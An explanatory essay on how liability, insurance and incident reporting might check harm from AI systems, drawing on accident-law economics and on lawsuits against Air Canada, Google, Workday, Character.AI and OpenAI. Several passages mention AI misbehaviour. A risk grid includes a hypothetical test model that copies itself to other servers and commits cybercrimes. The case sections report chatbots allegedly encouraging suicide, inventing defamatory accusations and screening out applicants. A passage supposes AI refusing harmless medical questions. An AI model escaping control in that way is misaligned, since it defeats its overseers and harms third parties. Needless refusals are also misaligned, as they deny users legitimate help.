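# Insurance, liability and incident response as checks on AI harm and sources of early warning

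## What insurance, liability and incident response are, and what is claimed for them

Liability, insurance and incident response are ordinary ways of dealing with accidents. Liability is a legal duty to pay for harm done to others. Insurance lets a company swap an uncertain loss for a fixed payment in advance. Incident response means detecting a failure, containing it, correcting it and learning from it. Airlines, hospitals and nuclear plants have long relied on all three. Economists, lawyers and insurers now disagree about how much they can do about harm from artificial intelligence (AI). Payments for such harm already vary widely. EconoFact's *Can Companies Insure Against AI’s Growing Risks?* (2026) reports that law firms have paid fines for citing court cases that an AI system made up, and that the AI company Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to settle a copyright suit.

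### One bad answer and its consequences

In an invented example, a hardware shop puts a chatbot on its website to answer questions about its products. The shop rents the underlying AI model from a company that trains such models. That company is the developer (a frontier developer, if its models are among the most capable), and the shop is the deployer, the company that uses the model in its own product or work. A customer asks how to clean a limestone floor, and the chatbot recommends a descaler. Descaler is an acid that damages limestone, and replacing the floor costs $6,000.

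The customer wants the $6,000 from the shop. Under a rule of negligence, the shop owes it only if reasonable care would have prevented the harm, so the dispute is about what the shop did beforehand, such as whether anyone tested the chatbot on questions about stone. Under strict liability, the shop pays whether or not it was careful, and the customer has to show only that the advice ruined the floor. Negligence is the usual rule. Courts keep strict liability mainly for especially dangerous activities, such as the use of explosives, according to *Liability for Accidents* (Shavell, 2005), a survey of the economics of the subject.

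The shop has a liability policy and hands the claim to its insurer. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, cites an estimate that liability insurers make 90 per cent of payments to the victims of such wrongs. (Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an AI insurance start-up, and so has an interest in arguments that favour insurers.) The shop pays a premium for the policy, and the insurer pays claims up to a set limit. Suppose the insurer covers 1,000 similar shops and expects 20 of them to face a $6,000 claim in a given year. It expects to pay out $120,000, or $120 per shop, and it might charge each shop $170, with the extra $50 covering its staff, its profit and the chance of a bad year.

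That arithmetic depends on the shops' accidents being mostly unrelated. If all 1,000 rent the same model and an update makes it recommend acid for limestone, the claims arrive together. These are called correlated losses. An insurer can protect itself against such a year by buying reinsurance, which is insurance for its own losses.

Before selling the policy, the insurer judged the risk and set the price and conditions of cover, a process called underwriting. An underwriter might ask how many conversations the chatbot has in a month, which subjects it may discuss and whether anybody reads the transcripts. Without good answers, the insurer faces adverse selection. The shops with the worst chatbots are the keenest to buy, and if everyone pays $170, careful shops start to drop out and leave the insurer with the bad risks. After the sale, the insurer also faces moral hazard, which is the weaker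 incentive to take care once insured. An owner who knows that the insurer will pay for the next floor has less reason to spend evenings reading transcripts. The *Glossary of Insurance Terms* from the NAIC, the association of US state insurance regulators, defines moral hazard as a matter of "personality characteristics", but for economists it requires only an owner who responds to costs.

The insurer pays for the floor and then raises the shop's premium from $170 to $400, with a discount if a clerk checks a sample of answers every week. It could also have made the shop pay the first $1,000 of any claim. Or it could have added an exclusion, which is a clause that removes a kind of loss from the policy, in this case any loss caused by what the chatbot writes. If the policy neither mentioned AI nor excluded it, the shop was relying on silent cover, and the insurer may have charged nothing for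 the risk. This is common at present. GovAI's *Underwriting the Agent Economy* describes insurers' exposure to AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on a user's behalf, as largely unpriced.

Meanwhile the shop's staff have work that no court or insurer will do for them. They switch the feature off and look for other customers who got the same advice. They discover that the chatbot never had access to the warnings on the product sheets, so they add the warnings, test the chatbot and switch it back on. While reading old transcripts, a clerk also finds a more dangerous answer from two weeks earlier, when the chatbot told another customer to pour the same descaler over bleach, a mixture that gives off chlorine gas. That customer had no bleach and skipped the step.

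The bleach answer was a near miss, an event that could have caused serious harm but did not. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, count near misses as incidents alongside harm events such as the ruined floor, and trace both back to earlier stages. The missing warnings were a hazard, a condition of the system itself. Once the shop put the chatbot in front of customers, the hazard became a situation in which something could go wrong. The ruined floor may also be a precursor, a smaller event that contains part of the chain of failures leading to a larger one, because the same missing warnings could have put someone in hospital. The insurer never heard of the bleach answer, because nobody lost money over it and so nobody made a claim.

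### Why a market does not manage this unaided

Suppose the shop's chatbot saves $20,000 a year in staff time while its mistakes cost customers $30,000. With no duty to pay for those mistakes, the shop keeps the chatbot as it is because it gains $20,000, even though the shop and its customers together lose $10,000. The $30,000 is an externality, a cost that falls on people outside the decision and isn't included in the price. Pollution is the textbook example. Helbling (2010) explains in *What Are Externalities?* that a factory that ignores the costs to its neighbours produces too much. Liability moves the $30,000 onto the shop's own accounts, so a $5,000 repair that prevents most of the mistakes would save the shop money.

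The people affected can rarely solve this problem themselves. The economist Ronald Coase pointed out in 1960 that victims can bargain with whoever is harming them, so in principle the customers could jointly pay the shop $5,000 to fix its chatbot. But Shavell lists several obstacles: victims are numerous and hard to organise, often do not know in advance who will injure them, and may not know they are at risk at all. If the chlorine had drifted into the flat next door, for example, the neighbour breathing it would never have heard of the shop.

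Another remedy is a tax equal to the expected harm, which Arthur Pigou proposed in 1920. To set the tax, the government must estimate the harm before it happens, whereas under strict liability a court only has to measure the harm that did happen. This gives liability an advantage for a new technology with a short record of accidents, provided that someone can trace the harm to its source.

Insurance also creates a smaller externality. Helbling treats moral hazard as one, because the policyholder decides how careful to be and the insurer bears part of the cost.

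A regulator could instead order every shop to test its chatbot before launch. Such rules apply before anyone is hurt, whereas a court acts afterwards. Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, names four considerations that decide which works better: whether the company or the authority knows more about the risk, whether the company could pay for all the harm it might do, whether its victims would in fact sue, and what each system costs to run. The shop knows its chatbot better than any ministry does, which favours liability. Rules look better for a company that is judgment-proof, meaning unable to pay the full damages it could owe, and for harm that victims cannot trace. The comparison on cost is mixed, because lawsuits cost nothing until harm occurs but are expensive after that. The estimates in Shavell's survey suggest a dollar or more in legal and administrative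 costs for each dollar that reaches a victim. Governments also combine the approaches, for instance by requiring companies to buy insurance or report incidents.

A company's own safety policy is weaker than any of these in one respect, because outsiders usually cannot enforce it. The shop may resolve to read every transcript and then give up in a busy December. Frontier developers face stronger temptations to abandon their policies. Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, describes companies racing for a market that could be worth trillions of dollars, where each bears the full cost of its safety research while competitors get much of the benefit.

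Customers enforce reputation from outside the firm by taking their business elsewhere. The economic models that Trout reviews suggest that a firm's reputation can often make up for what buyers do not know about a product's safety, though less reliably as competition increases. Reputation offers little to the neighbour with the chlorine in the flat, who would not have bought a descaler anyway and so has no business to take away.

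### Who gets hurt, and how badly

Trout sorts accidents on a grid, by whether they harm a customer or a third party, such as the neighbour, and by size and frequency, with $100 million as the threshold for a large accident. "Third party" here means someone who is not a customer. Insurers use the phrase for anyone other than the insurer and the policyholder, which includes the owner of the limestone floor.

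| | Harm to a customer | Harm to a third party |
|---|---|---|
| **Small and frequent** | A consumer follows faulty advice from an AI model and suffers a minor harm | A model reproduces someone else's copyrighted material |
| **Large, rare and sudden** | A company uses another firm's AI coding agent, which introduces a bug into a core technology platform and causes widespread shutdowns | A model still in testing copies itself to other servers and commits several major cybercrimes before anyone shuts it down |

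Trout leaves out small, rare accidents because they matter least. Trout also leaves out frequent disasters, arguing that companies suffering them would have enough reason to act without an insurer's help. The grid covers only accidents, since nobody can buy insurance for harm they intend to cause.

The table's categories are less distinct than they look. Some of the lawsuits that EconoFact describes accuse AI companies of helping people to commit suicide, or even murder, by failing to build in safeguards. Murder is deliberate, but the company is accused of carelessness, so that part of the case belongs with the accidents. The rows can overlap too. Each act of copying may do little harm to any one author, but a court can group thousands of authors into a single suit, and the company then faces one enormous bill for many small harms.

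Trout concludes from the grid that insurers can add the least where accidents are small and the victims are customers, because dissatisfied buyers already push companies to take care. They can add the most where accidents are large and harm third parties, because those victims have no business to take elsewhere and managers are most likely to neglect a danger they have never seen.

### Two separate claims

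People who recommend these mechanisms for AI make two claims that are easy to run together.

One claim is that liability, insurance and incident response reduce small, frequent harms. Trout, Dattani and Kvist, in *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, take their model from Benjamin Franklin's Philadelphia, where fire insurance rewarded safer building practices and punished reckless ones. Dattani and Kvist co-founded the company that Trout works for. An insurer that pays for a thousand ruined floors spreads the cost, but the payments don't prevent the damage. Insurance reduces harm only if fewer floors are ruined than if the shops had faced lawsuits and unhappy customers without an insurer. Trout calls this improvement a net regulatory effect, and it occurs only when the insurer's pricing, monitoring and conditions prevent more harm than moral hazard causes.

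The scholars Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff doubt this. In a passage that Trout quotes and answers, they argue that insurers are unlikely to price AI cover in ways that encourage companies to reduce the risk. A lack of data supports their view. Insurers set prices from the frequency and size of past losses, and CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* describes those data as missing for AI. Their doubt also fits Trout's own grid, which gives insurers the smallest role in small accidents to customers. If harms like the ruined floor do become rarer, the main reasons may be the threat of a lawsuit and the work of the staff who repaired the chatbot.

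The other claim is that insurance claims, premiums and incident reports from small failures can give early warning of rarer and much larger ones. Shaffer Shane, in *AI incident reporting*, a paper from the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British policy organisation, gives this as one of three reasons for the UK government to collect reports. The paper notes that news outlets have recorded more than 10,000 safety incidents in deployed AI systems since 2014. Something like this early warning happened in the shop, where a clerk checked the transcripts after the floor was ruined and found the chlorine advice. But only the transcripts contained the warning, and someone had to read them. The insurer's file would show a stone floor and a payment of $6,000, and the new premium is a single number. Even a complete and accurate set of claims about bad cleaning advice could contain nothing about the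 danger of the model that copies itself to other servers, if the two failures have no common cause.

Either claim could be true without the other, and the two aims may even conflict. Lawsuits and higher premiums make companies careful by making failure expensive, while early warning depends on companies being open about their failures. Wei and Heim, who studied incident reporting in nine safety-critical industries, found that few systems are meant both to teach lessons and to hold companies to account, because the two goals tend to call for opposite designs. The shop's owner has a good reason to send the bleach transcript to the developer, so that other shops can check their chatbots, but also has a reason to keep quiet about it, since the next injured customer's lawyer could use it to show that the shop already knew about the problem.

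## How the duty to pay damages makes companies more careful

Suppose an appliance retailer runs a chatbot that tells customers how to repair their washing machines. It saves the retailer $90,000 a year in phone calls. It also makes 400 errors a year, each of which ruins a $500 machine, so customers lose $200,000 a year. For $60,000 a year, the retailer could pay a technician to keep the chatbot supplied with the right manuals. That would prevent 75 per cent of the errors and save 300 machines a year, worth $150,000.

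The fix costs $60,000 and prevents $150,000 in damage, so it is worth making. If the retailer owes its customers nothing, it won't fix the chatbot, because it would bear the whole cost while they got the whole benefit. If it has to pay for every ruined machine, the fix cuts its yearly bill for damages from $200,000 to $50,000, which leaves it $90,000 better off after paying for the fix. A firm that must pay for the harm it causes has reason to take any precaution that costs less than it saves in damages.

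The central result in the economics of accident law is that having to pay damages makes companies more careful. Shavell (2002), in *Economic Analysis of Accident Law*, credits the legal scholar Guido Calabresi with the first analytical work on how liability rules change behaviour, in the 1960s, and Brown with the first formal proofs, in 1973. If *x* is spending on care, *p(x)* the resulting probability of an accident, and *h* the harm, society wants to minimise *x + p(x)h*. A firm that pays for all the harm bears exactly these costs, so it picks the *x* that is best for society.

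Some accidents usually still happen at the best *x*. If the retailer could prevent the last 100 errors only by having a person check every answer, it would spend a further $130,000 a year to save $50,000, so under this theory it should let those machines break.

### Negligence, strict liability and how much of the activity goes on

A judge stated much the same test decades before the economists did. In *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947), Learned Hand reasoned that a party is negligent if it fails to take a precaution whose burden, B, is less than the probability of a loss, P, multiplied by its size, L. The retailer fails this test because the precaution would have cost $60,000, less than the expected loss of $200,000. If a precaution is only partly effective, however, its burden should be compared with the reduction in expected harm. The formula as written would also require a fix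 costing $170,000, even though it would save only $150,000. Shavell doubts that judges make such calculations. They weigh risk against burden roughly, mostly from a sense of fairness, but they tend to demand more care where harm is more likely, larger or easier to avoid.

Under negligence, a retailer that skips the fix owes $150,000 for the 300 machines that reasonable care would have saved. If it buys the fix, it owes nothing. Under strict liability it also buys the fix, but still owes $50,000 for the 100 machines that break anyway. Both rules therefore lead the retailer to take the same care, but they differ in who bears the remaining harm.

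That difference affects whether the retailer should be running the chatbot at all.

| Rule | What the retailer does | Retailer's yearly gain | Gain to retailer and customers together |
|---|---|---|---|
| No liability | Runs the chatbot without the fix | $90,000 | −$110,000 |
| Negligence | Runs the chatbot with the fix | $30,000 | −$20,000 |
| Strict liability | Switches the chatbot off, since running it with the fix would lose $20,000 | $0 | $0 |

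Even with the fix, this chatbot does more harm than good. Only strict liability gives the retailer a reason to take that into account, because under negligence a careful firm does not have to pay for the harm that care fails to prevent. Shavell calls this the problem of activity levels, and illustrates it with people who keep their vicious dogs on a leash but walk them too often. The problem matters little for activities that are safe when done properly, but it could matter a good deal for AI systems that keep making harmful errors after their makers have taken every reasonable precaution.

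In the theory, strict liability has two further advantages. The court does not have to work out what the firm did, what it could have done, and what that would have cost. Strict liability also gives the firm a reason to take precautions that a court cannot observe, which the firm could neglect under a negligence rule. Shavell's example is how often a driver checks the mirror. Similarly, a court could easily establish whether the retailer had hired a technician, but would struggle to establish how attentively the technician read the manuals.

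Strict liability can, however, make victims careless. A customer who is certain to get a replacement machine has less reason to read the manual before taking the old one apart. The usual remedy is a defence of contributory negligence, under which victims who did not take reasonable care bear their own losses. With this defence, the court must judge what reasonable care would have been, as it does under a negligence rule, so strict liability loses much of its simplicity.

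Shavell (2018), in *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities*, explains that courts generally apply strict liability only to activities that are both dangerous and uncommon, and argues that they are wrong to require that the activity be uncommon. A chatbot on a shop's website would not qualify, however much damage it did, because such chatbots are common.

### When most victims never claim

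Suppose only one in five customers with a ruined machine collects the $500, instead of all of them. The retailer now pays 80 claims a year, or $40,000, and the fix would reduce that to 20 claims, or $10,000. The fix would cost $60,000 and save $30,000, so the retailer goes back to doing nothing, although the harm is as large as before. With these figures, the fix pays for itself only if at least 40 per cent of victims claim.

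One answer is to raise the damages for each successful claim. If courts multiply damages by five, each claimant receives $2,500. The 80 claims then cost $200,000, which equals the full harm, and the fix again saves $150,000. The general rule is to multiply the harm by one over the probability that the injurer will have to pay. *Deterrence and Damages*, a law review article, calls this the multiplier principle. In its example, a violation has a one-in-four chance of being punished, so the penalty should be four times the harm. Polinsky and Shavell argue in *Punitive Damages* that, for deterrence, courts should ordinarily award damages beyond the harm if, and only if, the injurer had a significant chance of escaping liability.

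*Penalizing Punitive Damages* (Calandrillo, 2010) criticizes American courts for requiring egregious conduct before they award punitive damages, and the Supreme Court for treating ten times the compensatory award as a ceiling. Because the retailer only skimped on manuals, a court would probably not multiply the damages it owes.

The multiplier is also hard to set in practice, because the court has to know what share of victims claim, and that share may rise with the size of the award. A customer who would not pursue $500 may well pursue $2,500. If half the victims then claim, the retailer without the fix pays $500,000 for $200,000 of harm, and it might abandon a chatbot that was worth keeping.

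*Medical Malpractice Reform*, a policy paper, estimates that under 2 per cent of malpractice victims ever file a lawsuit, and that about a third of the suits patients do file involve no malpractice. Making up for the victims who never sue would therefore mean multiplying damages by more than fifty, and some of those multiplied damages could fall on doctors who had done nothing wrong.

People harmed by the repair chatbot might not sue, for several reasons. Many would not know that the chatbot had harmed them, because the washing machine was already faulty before the repair and they may well blame the machine when it breaks down. Those who do suspect the chatbot must show that its instructions caused the damage, which is hard if they kept no copy of the conversation. And $500 rarely justifies hiring a lawyer. Group lawsuits help with legal costs by spreading the cost of one case over many people.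 One American court approved a settlement covering about six million users of diet drugs. But somebody must still discover that the losses have a common cause.

Some harms would go uncompensated even if the victims were well informed and determined to sue. In *The limits of liability*, Weil (2024) says that the use of AI to spread misinformation or interfere in an election is unlikely to lead to a claim. Weil's other example is a developer that publishes details of how it trained its model. Lagging competitors catch up, the leaders feel pressure to hurry, and one company eventually skips a precaution. No court could sensibly make the first developer pay for the resulting harm. Weil still wants liability at the centre of AI policy.

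### Developer, deployer or user

The theory also assumes that whoever pays damages can prevent the harm. In the early literature, including Calabresi's, the natural party to hold liable was the least-cost avoider, the one who could prevent the accident most cheaply. If an injurer can prevent a loss of 100 by spending 10 and the victim can prevent it by spending 20, only the injurer should act.

With the repair chatbot, the least-cost avoider depends on what went wrong. If the retailer loaded outdated manuals, the retailer can fix the problem most cheaply. Suppose instead that the underlying model tends to produce made-up steps whenever a manual is unclear, and 100 retailers rent that model. The developer could retrain it for $1 million, or $10,000 per retailer, while each retailer would need to spend $60,000 to catch the errors itself. The developer is then the least-cost avoider, although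 most customers have never heard of it and will complain to the retailer.

Making the retailer pay may still work, because the retailer and the developer already have a contract. A retailer facing $200,000 a year in claims can demand a better model, a lower price or a promise of reimbursement from the developer. Such bargaining is feasible between two companies, though hopeless for scattered victims. It is harder if the retailer is small and the developer offers everyone the same terms, or if the retailer can't tell which errors come from the model and which from its own manuals.

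Splitting damages among several companies can weaken each one's incentive to take precautions. Suppose a strict liability rule divides all damages equally between the developer, the retailer and a software firm that connected the chatbot to the website. Any one of them could buy the $60,000 fix, but its own share of the savings would be only $50,000, so none will buy it unless they agree to share the cost. A negligence rule avoids this problem if the court can identify which company was responsible for the precaution and make it pay for the whole loss.

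*How Does Tort Reform Affect Health Care Delivery?* (Courtemanche and Garuccio, 2026) describes another approach, joint and several liability, which lets a victim collect the full sum from any one of the liable parties. That party can then seek contributions from the others. Many American states have limited this rule. A 2005 reform in West Virginia, for instance, stopped plaintiffs from seeking full damages from a defendant who was 30 per cent or less at fault. Under such a limit, if a developer bore a small share of the blame for each of thousands of accidents, victims would find it hard to collect full damages from it in any of them.

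Shavell warns against focusing too much on finding a single "least-cost avoider", because in most accidents both sides should take precautions. That seems right for AI. The developer can train the model to admit when a manual is unclear, the retailer can keep it from being used on gas appliances, and the customer can unplug the machine before opening it. None of these precautions makes the others unnecessary.

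### Does liability make products safer in practice?

The best-known sceptics include Shavell, who built much of the theory. In *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability*, Polinsky and Shavell (2010) accept that liability can improve safety, but point out that companies already have reason to be careful because they lose sales when their products hurt people and because regulators set safety rules. Only the safety that liability adds beyond this should count in its favour. For widely sold products, they expect liability to add little safety, often too little to justify the legal costs.

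Their evidence comes from a period when product lawsuits in the United States multiplied. The makers of small aircraft spent $24 million on liability claims and legal defence in 1976 and $210 million in 1986. Fatal accident rates kept falling, but more slowly than before. John Graham studied car deaths from 1950 to 1988 and found no statistically discernible effect of liability. He also studied five specific hazards, including the fuel tank of the Ford Pinto, and concluded that liability had sometimes hastened a repair but had never been necessary for one. Lawsuits over the combined vaccine for diphtheria, whooping cough and tetanus rose from an average of two a year in 1978–1980 to 217 a year in 1985–1987, but the vaccine stayed essentially the same.

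Goldberg and Zipursky (2010), in *The Easy Case for Products Liability Law*, reply that this evidence comes from a handful of studies with crude measures, and that aircraft and vaccines are unusual products. An aircraft maker has strong reasons to prevent crashes even without lawsuits, and a vaccine maker has few alternative designs to choose from. They cite interviews from 1983 in which executives of large firms said liability influenced product design more than regulation or reputation did, though it often gave them no clear direction. They also object to treating liability, regulation and reputation as separate forces. A lawsuit can uncover facts that newspapers then print and regulators act on, so the sales lost to bad publicity may be partly an effect of liability.

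In *A Skeptical Attitude About Product Liability Is Justified*, a reply to their critics, Polinsky and Shavell (2010) note that the critics cite no study in which product liability reduced accident rates. They add that even if lawsuits worked by informing the press and regulators, accidents should have fallen as lawsuits multiplied.

The studies don't strongly support either side. Accident rates that have already dropped a long way tend to drop more slowly afterwards, so the aircraft figures are weak evidence that liability did nothing. The studies also measure what happened when liability grew, not what would happen without it. If the older negligence rules had already led manufacturers to take the most valuable precautions, adding liability would have little effect, but removing all of it might have a large one.

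The sceptical case is also weaker for AI than for cars or drugs, by Polinsky and Shavell's own reasoning. They expect liability to add little where regulation is strict and buyers are well informed. A new drug generally goes through four phases of clinical trials, but few chatbots go through anything comparable. Polinsky and Shavell also think the case for liability is stronger when the victims are strangers to the firm, such as fishermen after an oil spill, for the same reason that Trout gives insurers a larger role in such cases.

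Medicine allows a more direct test, because some American states have capped the damages that patients can win for pain and suffering and others have not. If liability makes hospitals careful, a cap should make them less so. Zabinski and Black (2022), in *The deterrent effect of tort law*, found that preventable injuries in hospitals did become more common after such caps. Jotwell, a journal that reviews legal scholarship, names the five states in their study as Florida, Georgia, Illinois, South Carolina and Texas. The published result covers certain non-fatal injuries. It is probably the best single piece of evidence that liability deters carelessness, but it does not settle the matter. Courtemanche and Garuccio, who reviewed more than 100 pieces of evidence on malpractice reforms, conclude that caps reduced the quantity of many services without generally making patients worse off. (The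 Kentucky Hospital Association, whose members have an interest in caps, paid for the review.)

If that conclusion is right, some of the care that doctors took for fear of lawsuits was wasted. An AI company could likewise add warnings to every answer or refuse harmless questions about medicine, neither of which would make anyone much safer.

### What broad strict liability would cost

Many legal scholars have concluded that victims will rarely be able to prove negligence or a defect, because it is hard to show why an AI system produced a particular output. They therefore favour making commercial AI companies strictly liable. In *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, Mark Geistfeld objects that they overlook the cost of insurance.

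Suppose a bad repair puts a customer in hospital, and the customer's health insurance covers the $10,000 bill. Under strict liability, the retailer must insure against the same bill. It adds the premium to the price of its washing machines, so the customer pays for cover twice. Geistfeld accepts that strict liability might reduce accidents when fault is too hard to prove. The people it protects would still be worse off if they valued the extra safety less than the cost of the extra insurance.

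This objection is serious for medical bills, since about 85 per cent of Americans had health insurance when Polinsky and Shavell wrote. It is much weaker for losses that victims would otherwise bear alone, such as a ruined washing machine, because few people insure their appliances against repair costs.

Liability may also discourage new products. The Cato Institute's *Does Product Liability Make Us Safer?* suggests that courts may be harder on unfamiliar risks than on familiar ones, which could keep a new product from replacing an older, more dangerous one. But *Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation* (Viscusi and Moore, 1993) found that, among manufacturers, low to moderate liability costs were associated with more product innovation and very high costs with less. At the average level in the sample, liability raised the intensity of firms' research and development by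 15 per cent.

Those firms could expect to keep much of the benefit of a safer design. AI developers often cannot, and Weil thinks no level of damages would solve this problem. A new way of stopping models from inventing repair steps is hard to keep secret, and any number of companies can use it at once. Suppose finding it would cost $10 million and save each of five developers $4 million in damages. Together they would save $20 million and come out $10 million ahead, but a developer that paid for the work alone would lose $6 million, so each would rather wait for another to do it. Weil suggests funding such research through prizes, public subsidies and private philanthropy.

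## Who pays today when an AI system causes harm

In November 2022, after a grandmother's death, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. It answered that passengers could buy a ticket at the normal price and claim the discount within 90 days. Air Canada's policy did not allow claims after the journey, and the airline refused to pay. Moffatt took the airline to a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia, which in February 2024 ordered it to pay C$812, including interest and fees.

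Few AI accidents have produced so clear an answer. In the larger cases the parties have settled privately or are still arguing.

| Case | Who faces the bill | Legal theory | Latest position | Money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Moffatt v. Air Canada* | Deployer | Negligent misrepresentation | Decided February 2024 | C$812 awarded |
| *Wolf River v. Google* | Developer running its own service | Defamation | Back in state court since January 2026 | $110–210 million claimed |
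| *Mobley v. Workday* | Software vendor | Employment discrimination | Dispute over group status, November 2026 | No sum set |
| *Garcia v. Character Technologies* | Developer, its founders and Google | Product liability and negligence | Settled January 2026 | Undisclosed |
| *Raine v. OpenAI* | Developer | Product liability and negligence | OpenAI denied responsibility in November 2025 | No sum set |
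| *California v. OpenAI* | Developer | Unfair competition and public nuisance | Filed 16 November 2026, no ruling | $2,500 per violation, plus profits |

### The company that runs the chatbot

The tribunal treated Moffatt's case as negligent misrepresentation. A company must take reasonable care to give its customers accurate information, and must compensate them for losses from reasonably relying on a mistake. Air Canada argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, but the tribunal rejected this because the chatbot was part of the airline's website. Air Canada also pointed out that the chatbot's answer linked to a page with the correct policy, but the tribunal saw no reason for a customer to trust one part of the site more than another.

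Moffatt had kept a screenshot, which most people would not have done. The tribunal's decisions do not bind other courts, and nobody sued whoever had built the chatbot, so the case settles little about developers. But its main point has since become law in California, where AB 316, in force since January 2026, bars anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from defending a lawsuit by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

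### False statements, and whether Section 230 protects them

In late 2024, Wolf River Electric, a solar installer in Minnesota, noticed customers cancelling contracts. According to PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI generated claims*, former customers said Google searches had led them to believe that the company had settled a lawsuit with the state attorney general over deceptive sales practices. The government had never sued it. Wolf River blames AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries that Google places above its search results.

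The Volokh Conspiracy's *Google Missed Key Deadline in Suit Alleging Google's AI Libeled Business* (2026) reports that one customer cancelled a $150,000 contract with Wolf River, a local business. Wolf River put its 2024 losses at $24.7 million and later estimated its total damages at $110 million to $210 million. Google tried to move the case to federal court, where judges are more likely to dismiss cases early, but it missed a 30-day deadline. On 9 January 2026 a federal judge sent the case back to Minnesota's courts, which have yet to decide whether Google must pay.

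Under American defamation law, a private person or business generally has to show that the publisher was at least negligent, while a public figure must show that the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored that possibility. Wolf River appears to be a private plaintiff and can point to cancelled contracts, so its case is stronger than most. Mark Walters, a radio host, was a public figure and had no comparable losses. ChatGPT had produced a false claim that he stood accused of embezzlement, but the journalist who received it didn't believe it. In May 2025 a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI, partly because ChatGPT showed users warnings about errors. Public figures can still get past the first stage of a lawsuit. Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) reports that Google failed in July to have the activist Robby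 Starbuck's suit over false statements by its AI dismissed.

Section 230, part of a 1996 American law, protects Google Search but may not protect Google's AI. It bars courts from treating a website as the publisher of information that someone else provided. If a user posts a lie about a plumber on a forum, the plumber can sue the user but not the forum. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Large Libel Models Ruling in Germany, Allowing Liability Against Google AI* (2026) argues that AI companies lack this protection when their systems make up accusations. The statute defines an information provider as anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating the information, and a model that produces an accusation found in none of its sources has created it.

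That argument fits Wolf River's case, because the company alleges that none of the pages Google cited contained the false claims. It is less convincing when a chatbot accurately summarises a newspaper article that was wrong, because the falsehood then came from the newspaper. Section 230 also matters less when the complaint is about a product's design. In *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), a federal appeals court let parents sue the maker of Snapchat over a filter that displayed the user's speed, which they said had encouraged their sons to drive fast before a fatal crash. Their claim did not depend on what anyone posted with the filter.

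Germany has no Section 230, and in 2026 a Munich court issued a temporary injunction against Google because its AI Overviews had wrongly linked two publishers to scams. The court treated the summaries as Google's own statements. Google argued that users could check the linked sources, but the court replied that a chance to disprove a statement does not usually excuse the person who made it. This is close to what the Canadian tribunal told Air Canada. MediaPost's *Google Challenges Court Ruling Of False AI-Generated Claims* (2026) reports that Google is contesting the decision.

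### The vendor behind the employer

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with disabilities, applied for more than 100 jobs through employers that used software from Workday, and got none. In 2023 he sued Workday instead of the employers. Mobley alleges disparate impact, meaning that the software screened out protected groups at a higher rate, whether or not anyone intended it. In 2024 Judge Rita Lin dismissed the claim of intentional discrimination but let the rest continue, on the theory that Workday might have acted as the employers' agent.

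Lin again sided mostly with the applicants on 22 June 2026. Black Enterprise's *Workday Loses Bid To Dismiss AI Hiring Bias Lawsuit* (2026) reports that she allowed claims under California's employment law as well as federal disability law. Workday had objected that California law should not cover a Texan applying for a job in Texas. Lawyers on *The Class Action Weekly Wire*, a podcast from Duane Morris, a law firm that defends employers, explain that the objection failed because the plaintiffs allege that the scoring and rejections came from Workday's operations in California. If that reasoning survives, a vendor could face claims under one state's law from applicants across the country.

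How much Workday could owe depends on how many people can sue together. More than 15,000 have joined the age discrimination claim against it, and the plaintiffs want to represent others who applied over six years. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) describes two filings of 10 November in which Workday asked the court to reject the wider group and break up the existing one. Workday says the proposed classes would include millions of applicants. It also says that its customers switch on and configure the tools, that two companies built them, and that it made none of the hiring decisions.

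This case puts the earlier argument about the least-cost avoider before a judge. An employer can read the applications that the software ranks low, but only the vendor can compare rejections across more than 11,500 customers and notice that older applicants do worse everywhere. A single rejected applicant can notice almost nothing. If the court breaks up the groups, most of those applicants will probably never sue on their own, so Workday will have less incentive to look for the problem.

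### Deaths after conversations with chatbots

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after forming a close attachment to a chatbot on Character.AI, an app for conversations with fictional characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the app's maker, its two founders and Google that October. She alleged that the company had failed to build in safeguards and had not responded adequately when her son spoke of harming himself.

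Her lawyers had to establish that the app was a product at all. The maker of a defective product can be strictly liable, whereas a suit over words alone runs into constitutional protection for speech. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway ruled that the app could count as a product where the complaint concerned its design, and declined at that stage to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. (Strict liability for a bad *design* is often less strict than it sounds. In many states the plaintiff must show that a reasonable alternative would have been safer, which is not far from showing negligence.)

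No jury applied any of this. Duffy (2026), in *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*, reports that the defendants settled Garcia's case and four others in January 2026 without disclosing the terms. The families presumably received compensation, but other companies did not learn how much such a death could cost them or whether a court would have blamed the chatbot.

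Causation is the main dispute in *Raine v. OpenAI*. Adam Raine, who was 16, began using ChatGPT for schoolwork in 2024 and died by suicide in April 2025. His parents allege that the chatbot encouraged him and gave him detailed instructions. OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused the death. According to Thubron's *OpenAI blames teen's suicide on his "misuse" of ChatGPT*, the company replied in November 2025 that Adam had broken its terms of service, which forbid users to ask about suicide, and that his suicidal thoughts had begun years before he used the product. The family's lawyer answered that Adam had used ChatGPT in the way it was programmed to act.

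OpenAI's defence has a long history, since courts traditionally treated suicide as a separate act that broke the chain of causation, though they made exceptions. But blaming the user for misuse seems weak when the misuse is so easy to foresee, and a developer that writes a rule against asking about suicide plainly expects some users to ask.

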